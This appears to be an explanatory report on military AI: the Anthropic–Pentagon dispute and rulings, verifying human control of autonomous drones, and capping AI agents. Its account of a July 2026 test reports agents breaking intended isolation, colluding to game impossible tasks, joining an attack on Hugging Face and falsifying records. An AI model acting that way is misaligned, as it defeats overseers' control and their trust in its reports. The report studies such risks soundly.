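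In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new deployment of Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

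Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing laws had not anticipated. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

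The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in doing what Anthropic feared: conducting mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or using autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

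If Parnell was right, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide, and the Pentagon has the stronger claim to make military decisions in a democracy. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit on weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Within two months of Parnell's statement, the Pentagon also approved a manual saying it might need completely autonomous systems. Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out a use the Pentagon's own rules allowed.

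On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

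### Two laws, two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in California and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington.

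The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's main justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that the company lacked the access to do so, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press.

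Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The officials' own conduct weakened their case. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also noted that officials had treated the company as essential to national security when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but as a danger to it when they made the designation.

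Anthropic won a ruling that protected it from punishment, but the ruling did not restore its restrictions. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so the government did not have to accept Anthropic's terms.

On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, as the law uses the term, by training it not to perform certain tasks. This did not require a bad motive, because the law is about what a supplier does to a product's function.

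MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

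The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin called the military restrictions purely contractual, whereas Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic could not change a model the Pentagon had already installed but could train the next one to refuse certain orders. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it and might catch such refusals, though no test can cover every situation in a war.

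The 200 drones illustrate Katsas's concern. If Claude were assigning their targets and stopped halfway through because it judged that the attack had become autonomous warfare, the officer could lose the drones and perhaps the battle. But a built-in limit has to work this way to restrain a customer who wants to ignore it. The ruling leaves AI companies in a difficult position, because the military can easily break a contract restriction undetected, while a restriction built into the model can be grounds for excluding the company that made it.

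In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of work the designation covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

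### What other suppliers accepted

At the height of the dispute, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his remark is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Under Hegseth's January order, any supplier signing a new contract should have had to accept "any lawful use", whatever safeguards it added. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

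AI companies face a problem like the two states' in the payoff table. A company that refuses alone loses the contract, and the military gets a similar product elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal could have prevented the uses it objected to only if every supplier of comparable models had also refused. Even then, the government could have tried to compel one of them, as Hegseth had threatened, or adapted a model that anyone can download.

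NSPM-11 makes it harder for a supplier to impose limits after a sale. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also calls for models from several suppliers, which would reduce each supplier's bargaining power.

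The ban on disabling a system makes military sense, because no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its software during a battle. A company can still decline to sell, or try to negotiate restrictions before it signs. It is most likely to get them if its product is hard to replace. Even after calling Anthropic a security risk, the government discussed using the company's new model, Mythos. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it in April.

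A joint refusal by the largest AI companies would most affect the agents that plan attacks and direct swarms, which may need the companies' most capable models. It would restrict the drones themselves much less, because the software that recognises a tank and steers towards it is small and cheap, and an army can buy it from many other companies.

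## Can anyone check whether a weapon was under human control?

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to its contract, and a government that signed a treaty with a rival would know even less about the rival's weapons. Inspectors who examined a drone on its base could not confirm that a person would control its attacks. They would have a better chance after an attack, if the army had kept sealed records of it or investigators had recovered the wreckage. Sealed records are only a proposal so far, but Ukrainian specialists already take Russian drones apart to learn how they find their targets.

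### Why inspection before an attack fails

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because bomb bays, guns and missile mounts are visible from outside, as Altmann notes. But around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024 and are unlikely to give them up. A treaty would probably have to allow drones that people control and restrict those that choose their own targets, though the same aircraft can operate either way.

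The 200 drones in the valley would carry the same cameras, processors and explosives whether or not they were under human control. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that switching from human control to full autonomy could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. The army could also load a different program after the inspectors left, which Lamberth and Scharre point out is far quicker than building another missile.

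Armies are also unlikely to let inspectors read their weapons' software. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, writes that states want inspectors to treat their weapons as "black boxes", and that examining large numbers of drones one by one would soon overwhelm any inspectorate. A state could instead show inspectors what its drones do, but it could easily keep the forbidden function switched off during the demonstration.

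Two honest inspectors with full access to a system might still disagree about whether it is a fully autonomous weapon. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding this objectively.

Gubrud and Altmann hoped that inspectors could detect the preparations instead. They expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. This is still plausible for a robotic warship or a large combat aircraft, but less so for small drones, because terminal guidance uses much of the same software as autonomous target selection. A test in which a drone recognises and hits a moving vehicle looks much the same whether a person or the software picked the vehicle.

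Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting features that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Such a rule would be much easier to verify, but Ukraine could hardly accept it during the war.

### What inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. An inspection has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that it puts the inspected state in danger. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

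Their mathematical model shows how good the inspectors need to be. In a simplified version that ignores the discounting of future gains, a state will comply if:

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if it is caught. G is what the state gains if the programme succeeds, and c is the programme's cost.

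Suppose s is 20 per cent, R is 10, G is 40 and c is 2. The right-hand side is then 6 and the left-hand side is 2 + 8d, so the state will comply only if inspectors have at least a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The model assumes that everybody learns of a new weapon once it exists. But forbidden software might stay secret until a war, in which case successfully building it would not expose the state. The left-hand side would fall to 8d, and inspectors would need at least a 75 per cent chance of catching the state.

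The inspectors might reach 75 per cent only by reading the program that recognises targets. They would also learn what fools it, such as a paint pattern that makes it classify a tank as a bus. Their government could paint its tanks that way and defeat all 200 drones, so the inspected army would be safer without the agreement. If no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, the two states cannot make a deal even if both would prefer one.

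Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

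Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but that the information they collect can give the monitoring state a military advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this could become a vicious circle in agreements on advanced AI. A state that fears spying provides less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

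Daley proposes monitoring in which inspectors learn only whether a state is complying, and the state can check what they collected. He calls it conjecture whether this would work at large AI data centres against a hostile government. A drone's software poses a similar problem.

### Ways to make inspection less intrusive

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed several ways around these obstacles. The main one is to open only part of a drone to inspectors. The army would keep most of the software secret, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. They could examine the part that releases the weapon and a "checkpoint", a short program that every command to that part must pass through. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from the secret navigation software but accept the command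 to fire only from a human operator.

This would suit a large drone that drops bombs better than the 200 drones in the valley, which attack by flying into their targets, so their navigation software also delivers the explosive. The checkpoint would have to control the fuse, and the operator would need a working link to arm it shortly before impact. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that existing systems would need substantial changes and that a checkpoint might slow them down.

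Inspectors could also look for AI chips without reading any code. Mittelsteadt cited a forecast that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be made only for AI, but warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones.

In November 2026, UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 are manufactured* reported on a Russian jet drone that had landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field. The drone compared camera images with stored pictures to stay on its route, using a Chinese counterpart of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Another Russian drone used a similar computer to detect and track interceptors. An inspector who found the computer could not tell from it whether it had been used for navigation or for tracking interceptors. Russia also tries to conceal the markings on some of its components.

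Two more of Mittelsteadt's ideas deal with software that changes after inspectors leave. One uses a hash, a short code that a formula computes from a file. The hash of the whole Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, is only 64 characters long. Inspectors would keep the hash of an approved program and compute it again on a later visit. A different result would show that somebody had changed the program. A device on the drone could also broadcast the hash regularly.

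The drawback is that armies also change their software for legitimate reasons. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and lead other states to assume the worst. In the war in Ukraine, where both sides constantly modify their drones, such alarms would be routine.

The other idea relies on the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it, without access to the code. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA that detected malicious software this way more than 99 per cent of the time. But power lines, jamming equipment and wear in the chips can alter the signal, and drones at the front constantly fly through jamming.

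Mittelsteadt also considered scrambling a program so that it still runs but inspectors cannot understand it. Inspectors could then compare two versions without learning how either works. At the time, DARPA estimated that a day's effort could defeat the best scrambling techniques.

Mittelsteadt presented all of these as possibilities for engineers to investigate, and no army is publicly known to have fitted them to its drones. Much of the later research on verifying AI agreements concerns the data centres where companies train and run large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers rules for these data centres, concedes that narrow military uses may often need only small-scale AI.

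### A sealed record of one attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed that an army prove a person had controlled each attack its drones made, rather than prove that the drones could never attack by themselves. Gubrud (2014) wrote in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a ban on the weapons "as such" may be impractical to verify, but that a requirement for human control may be practical to verify.

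The scheme depends on hashes, and a toy version shows how they work. Suppose the record of an attack consists only of the time of the order, 14:05:32. Multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and add the results:

(1 × 1) + (4 × 2) + (0 × 3) + (5 × 4) + (3 × 5) + (2 × 6) = 56

The army gives the inspectors the number 56 and keeps the time secret. If it later produces a record that gives the time as 14:05:42, the sum is 61, and the inspectors know the record has changed. This toy hash is easy to cheat because many other times also add up to 56. With the hash functions that engineers use, it is practically impossible to find a second record that produces the same code, or to work backwards from the code to the record.

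Suppose a drone armed with a missile is circling over the valley. The operator and the commander have each unlocked the system with a physical key that identifies them.

A "black box" at the control station stores the video the operator sees, the commands, and a camera view of the console that includes the operator's hands. The stored video shows a tank appearing on the operator's screen at 14:05:10.

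At 14:05:32 the operator orders the attack. A second device, the "glass box", computes a hash of the record up to that moment and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because everyone would know how the device's hardware and software worked, so no state would need to fear a hidden function.

At 14:05:34 the drone fires. A glass box on the drone detects the launch, records the time and computes a hash of the drone's data. The station immediately sends its code to the drone, and the glass box stores that too. The stored code shows that the drone and the station were in contact.

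A few weeks later, inspectors from an international treaty body visit the base, download the codes and check that the glass boxes work. The army keeps the video. Altmann suggests the army could also send the codes through a secure connection.

The following spring, somebody alleges that the drone attacked by itself. The treaty body asks for the original records, which by now have lost most of their military value, and computes their hashes. If the hashes match the stored codes, nobody has altered the records since the attack. The records must also show that the order came before the launch. If the software had fired by itself at 14:05:34 and the operator had pressed the button at 14:05:40 to cover it up, the times would be in the wrong order. The two clocks would have to agree closely, because when an operator does order an attack, the two times may differ by only a second or two.

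The treaty body could also request records at random. If an army recorded 10,000 attacks in a year and 100 of the records were false, a random sample of 100 would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one false record, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance. The inspectors would still have to recognise that the record was false.

The number of records to request would be partly a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. He describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

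A thief who stole the treaty body's database could learn how often each station had attacked and when, because the database stores times with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. An army might want to delay handing over even the hashes until a battle was over.

### Drones destroyed in their own attack

Unlike the drone in the example, most small attack drones in Ukraine do not return. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes.

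This variant provides weaker evidence, because one party holds both records and no inspector can compare them with a box on the drone. It also needs a working link in the last seconds, when a drone is low and close to enemy jammers. If the link failed after an operator marked a tank and terminal guidance completed the attack, the record would end when the link did. It could not show whether the drone hit that tank or selected another. Altmann says rules for such weapons still need to be devised.

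The original proposal would also require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. That was a modest demand in 2013, when armed drones were mostly large aircraft. An army that used 300,000 small drones a month would have to register 10,000 a day. Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapon, but this is more likely to be true of a reusable aircraft than of a cheap disposable drone. Registering control stations instead of drones might be more practical, since there are far fewer stations.

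### Evidence from behaviour and wreckage

Kallenborn would rely on evidence that does not depend on the attacker's cooperation, such as reaction speed. If drones react to events much faster than people can, battlefield sensors might record it. But a drone with terminal guidance also reacts instantly when its target swerves, even though a person picked the target. Speed is more revealing when a drone switches targets, but an observer would still have to know when the second target came into view. A state could also program its drones to wait ten seconds before attacking, though it would then lose much of the advantage of autonomy.

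Altmann also treats suspiciously fast reactions as a reason to request records. Another reason would be a swarm splitting into so many independent groups that its army could not plausibly have had enough operators for them.

Wreckage can reveal more. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and software as well as the hardware. The findings differ greatly in value:

| Finding | Weight | Reason |
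|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver and no fibre-optic cable | Strong | Nobody could have controlled the drone in flight, although it may have flown to fixed coordinates |
| Software that lists types of object to attack | Strong | The drone could choose targets, although the crew may have switched this function off |
| No processor able to analyse images | Fairly strong, against autonomy | The drone could not have recognised a tank, although it might have homed in on a radar |
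| An AI chip | Weak | The chip may serve navigation, terminal guidance or the choice of targets |
| A working radio modem | Weak | An operator could have controlled the drone but may not have done so |

Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. This evidence has become weaker as cheap general-purpose computers have started to process images.

Most published findings from Ukraine are of the weak kind. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined a new version of the Shahed attack drone and found an infrared camera, a radio modem, equipment for sending video or group commands, and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The drone might have found its own targets, or somebody might have watched the video and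 chosen them. When the same agency found a Jetson in a Russian cruise missile in 2026, it said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI (*DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*).

Examining two drones of the same model can also lead to different conclusions about whether a person could control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2U drones examined by Ukrainian specialists lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But RBC-Ukraine reports that the V2U that Ukrainian intelligence took apart in June 2025 contained a mobile-phone modem that could have let a pilot fly it. Russia may have removed the modem later or built both versions. An investigator therefore needs the particular drone that made an attack, not just another of the same model.

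### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, the Molniya, was flying towards a petrol station when it hit an apartment building and exploded, killing three civilians. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, published by Tom's Hardware, summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian air-defence commanders and the forensic team. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

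Several findings suggest that the drone attacked without human control. It flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. Investigators recovered guidance computers from this attack and from intact test drones. Russia had not encrypted the computers, so investigators could examine the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that listed the types of object to attack. In earlier Russian drones with AI guidance, a pilot generally still had to confirm the target, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that a Molniya that hit another Ukrainian facility had no visible control antenna and carried only a camera and a computer.

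A lack of radio signals alone would not have been enough, because fibre-optic drones do not transmit any either. The code makes the evidence much stronger than in Libya, where nobody published anything from inside a Kargu-2.

Even so, the evidence does not fully establish whether a person or the software chose the target. Russian operators launched the drone towards the petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the exact point to hit. If the crew had selected that particular petrol station, Russia could argue that a person chose the target and the software only aimed, but if they had sent the drone to find any petrol station, the software made the choice. The stored terrain images might show where the drone was meant to go, but only the crew's orders could settle the question. The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia,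 so a treaty body would want to examine the computers itself.

### How a state could cheat

The simplest way to get around the glass boxes is to attack without them. An army could keep some drones off the register and load them with forbidden software. Random checks would never find these attacks, because the treaty body can only draw from the codes it has. But if investigators found the wreckage of a drone that had hit a bus at 14:20, and no control station had a code for that time, the army would have broken the rules on records, whether a person or software chose the target. That violation would be much easier to prove than autonomy. Investigators would need a serial number or some other link between the drone and its owner, especially in Ukraine, where both armies use similar parts.

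A state could also record everything but reduce the person's role to a formality. One operator might approve 200 attacks in a minute, leaving 0.3 seconds for each. The glass boxes would reveal this, because the codes would show 200 orders from one station within a minute, but they would not reveal whether an operator who spent ten seconds on each target had simply approved whatever the software proposed.

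Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the software's assessment. Inspectors could at least check whether the stored video was clear enough to show the difference. A treaty could also set a minimum time per decision, which would be easy to verify but would not guarantee that commanders used the time well.

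An army could also forge the record before the glass box sealed it. The hash would not detect this, because it only shows whether anyone changed the record afterwards. For example, the army could feed the console camera generated video of a pair of hands while software gave the orders. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. Inspectors could make forgery harder by sealing the camera as well as the glass box, or by comparing the videos with staff rosters and interviewing the operators.

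Encryption and self-destruction would mainly hinder the forensic approach, and Kallenborn warns that sophisticated military drones may have both. Investigators could read the computers from Zaporizhzhia because Russia had not protected them. A treaty that punished states based on such evidence would give them a reason to protect their computers. An explosive charge might destroy the computer but leave the antenna, so investigators would probably still learn something. Neither measure would affect a sealed record at the control station.

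Finally, a state could refuse to hand over its records. It might say that they contained secrets, or that a shell had destroyed the control station, which would often be true in a war. The treaty body would then have a code that proved an attack had taken place but not who had controlled it. A treaty could require states to keep a second copy far from the front and treat an unexplained refusal as a breach. An army that had lost 5 per cent of its records overall but 60 per cent of those the treaty body asked for would also need to explain the difference.

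Governments are wary of giving outsiders access to their systems, as Türkiye's statement on source code and training data showed. The glass-box scheme would not require states to share either, but the video would reveal how a drone's sensors and controls worked. Waiting up to a year might not make that harmless, because an army may use the same model of drone for much longer.

### What has been built

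Of these methods, only forensic work is regularly used to investigate autonomy. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes a laboratory under the defence ministry where specialists dismantle each recovered drone, trace its components to their makers and work out what each part does. In October 2026 they were still trying to identify the purpose of a sensor found a week or two earlier. They need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months. The laboratory studies the drones in order to defeat them, and nobody has given an international body a similar collection of wrecks or the staff to study them.

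Parts of the glass-box scheme already exist. According to Altmann, armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and software for computing hashes is widely used. But Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 proposal a "conceptual sketch", and in 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to develop the glass boxes, test them in simulations and study systematically how states might cheat. Tests on real weapons would need governments' cooperation.

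States could begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests they could give hashes of their attack records to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A government falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then clear itself. The targeting records required by the US Senate's draft defence bill would provide some of the necessary data, but they would stay with the Pentagon.

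## Can the number of AI agents be capped, and the cap checked?

Investigators can take a drone apart, but the AI agents that plan attacks or direct a swarm leave nothing on the battlefield to examine. A government could try to cap how many agents run at once or how many further agents each may start. Outsiders have no established way to count agents, so most verification proposals focus on the processors that agents run on. Inspectors may eventually be able to check a limit on large data centres, but a few hundred agents, enough to direct a swarm, could run on too little hardware for most of these checks to detect.

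### The July 2026 incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intends most agents in its training and tests to stay isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of the agents in this test found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

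The test included some impossible tasks by mistake, and many agents given these tasks worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to other agents.

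The number of agents in contact mattered more than the number running. A cap of 5,000 agents would still have allowed a group of 1,200. A limit on how many agents may communicate would address the danger better, but these agents made contact even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An army could break such a limit unintentionally, and a rival might not believe it was an accident.

About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents. This is a problem for enforcement, because an inspector counting agents would probably start with their records. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. None of the agents in the incident controlled a weapon, and their task was to break into software, so the incident is weak evidence of how often military agents would falsify records.

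### Who has proposed caps

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a register of AI agents designed mainly for civilian use. Each agent would have an entry linked to a legally responsible person or organisation. Before using the agent, its owner would set how many copies or helper agents it may start, how many generations of them there may be, and where they may run. Software would check each new agent against these rules before the agent started. The owner has to set the rules in advance because agents can multiply faster than a person can approve them.

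Limiting how many agents each agent can start does little without a limit on the number of generations. If each agent may start five others and the limit is three generations, one agent can lead to a total of 156, including itself (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). A fourth generation would raise the total to 781.

Blycha and colleagues also apply the scheme to defence. A mission plan would state which kinds of agent may copy themselves and for how many generations, even after the radio link fails. If a commander withdrew the first agent's authority, all its descendants would lose theirs, and a special chip could enforce this on a drone. The withdrawal order would still have to reach the drone, so the plan would also set limits at which the drone's authority expired automatically.

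This scheme would help an army control its own agents but would do much less to reassure an enemy. It relies partly on banks, companies and other organisations refusing to deal with unregistered agents, and an army cannot refuse to deal with agents that are attacking it. Blycha and colleagues concede that the scheme cannot stop anyone from copying a freely available model onto hardware outside it. They have left its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

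Related work also concerns civilian AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, includes groups of agents that copy themselves among the failures it examines, but makes no policy recommendations. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits, similar to emission standards, on how much agency a system may have rather than on how many agents may run. Self-replication is also a common red line in international statements on AI safety.

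It is unclear whether any government has proposed a cap on the number of military AI agents. The 2026 Geneva draft would have limited the number of attacks, but that would not have capped the number of agents, because 200 agents can plan a single attack.

### What counts as one agent

Reid and colleagues define an agent based on a language model as a system that works in a loop, planning a step, taking it and observing the result. The model does the planning, and the software around it turns the plan into actions. One running copy of a model can serve many loops at once, much as one web server handles many visitors, so counting models doesn't give the number of agents.

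Suppose an army wants software to assign targets to 200 drones. Its engineers could build one agent that deals with each drone in turn, 200 agents that deal with one drone each, or one agent that starts a helper agent for ten seconds whenever a drone reports a target. If 20 helpers were working at any moment, the third design would run only 21 agents at once but start 7,200 an hour. All three designs might send the drones the same orders, yet a cap of 50 agents at once would forbid only the second.

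Definitions also differ on whether drones count as agents. Blycha and colleagues include physical devices such as autonomous drones, as well as any system of several agents acting together, so a swarm of 200 autonomous drones would count as 201 agents, the 200 drones plus the swarm itself. Reid and colleagues cover only agents based on language models, so a drone with a small image-recognition program would not count. In a negotiation, each state would have a reason to prefer the definition that left out its own systems.

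Even with an agreed definition, a count would quickly go out of date. An agent is mostly a set of files, which an army can easily copy and store until it needs them. An inspector who found 100 agents running on Monday would not know how many could be running on Tuesday.

### Limiting processors instead

Agents need processors to run, so a limit on computing power indirectly caps their number. Suppose a treaty allows an army 10,000 AI processors, and each produces 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a second. Together they produce 20 million tokens a second, which is enough to run 400,000 agents if each agent needs 50 tokens a second.

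The number of agents can rise without any new processors. If better software doubled each processor's output, hardware that supported 400,000 agents would support 800,000. To keep the number at 400,000, the parties would have to halve the limit to 5,000 processors, and after three doublings they would have to cut it to 1,250. The army could also run more agents by using smaller models, or agents that spend half their time waiting.

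*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a general problem. A fixed limit on compute probably cannot hold indefinitely, because chips are becoming more numerous and more powerful, and algorithms more efficient. The paper proposes monitoring the most advanced AI so that governments have time to understand it and prepare defences before it spreads.

That would do little about small groups of agents. At the rate given above, 200 agents would need only five processors, and a group the size of the one in the July incident would need 30. The paper is mainly about activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A much lower threshold would require monitoring consumer equipment, because 100 high-end gaming processors have about the same computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

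### Six ways to check a data centre

A limit on the number of processors a state may own is the simplest to verify. The state declares what it has, and inspectors look for hidden data centres without needing to know what the processors are doing. To check a cap on agents, inspectors would also have to confirm that the state had described its computing work truthfully and was not running anything else on the same machines.

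The paper describes six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle do the whole job, and together they would make cheating harder.

| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they have run | Some features exist, but experts could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
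| Sensors outside the chips | Power use or other readings do not match the declared work | Technical problems remain, and readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a breach | Could start soon, but depend on staff loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Answers are inconsistent or reveal a breach | Could start soon, but staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking uncover a breach | Already in use, but other states may be unable to check the evidence |

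Records from the chips would be the most informative, but the chips would have to be secure against the state that owns them. Chip security has a poor record so far. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security chip, despite its high security certification. Designers usually cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million AI processors, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, could cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

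External sensors avoid that problem but leave a margin of error. If they could measure a data centre's work only to within 5 per cent, an army with 10,000 processors could hide the work of 500, enough to run 20,000 agents in the illustration.

Whistleblowers and interviews are more promising for detecting the development of a large model than for detecting small deployments of agents, because development involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Running a few thousand agents on an existing model takes far fewer people. According to the paper, staff-based methods and external sensors are unlikely to catch small deployments reliably. Chip records and network taps might, but they need much more development. The methods states could introduce soonest are therefore poorly suited to counting agents.

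### Opening a military data centre

An army would have strong reasons to refuse to share chip records or allow network taps, because the data would include its orders and targets. Confidential computing might solve this. Both sides would agree on a test program that runs in a protected part of a chip and releases only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. The army could also store its own classified data and delete it after a few days if inspectors found no discrepancy.

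These precautions require the inspecting state to trust that the chips have no hidden flaws, and the army to trust that the inspectors' devices cannot spy on it or sabotage its computers. Power sensors would reveal less, but a sudden rise in activity might still give away preparations for an attack.

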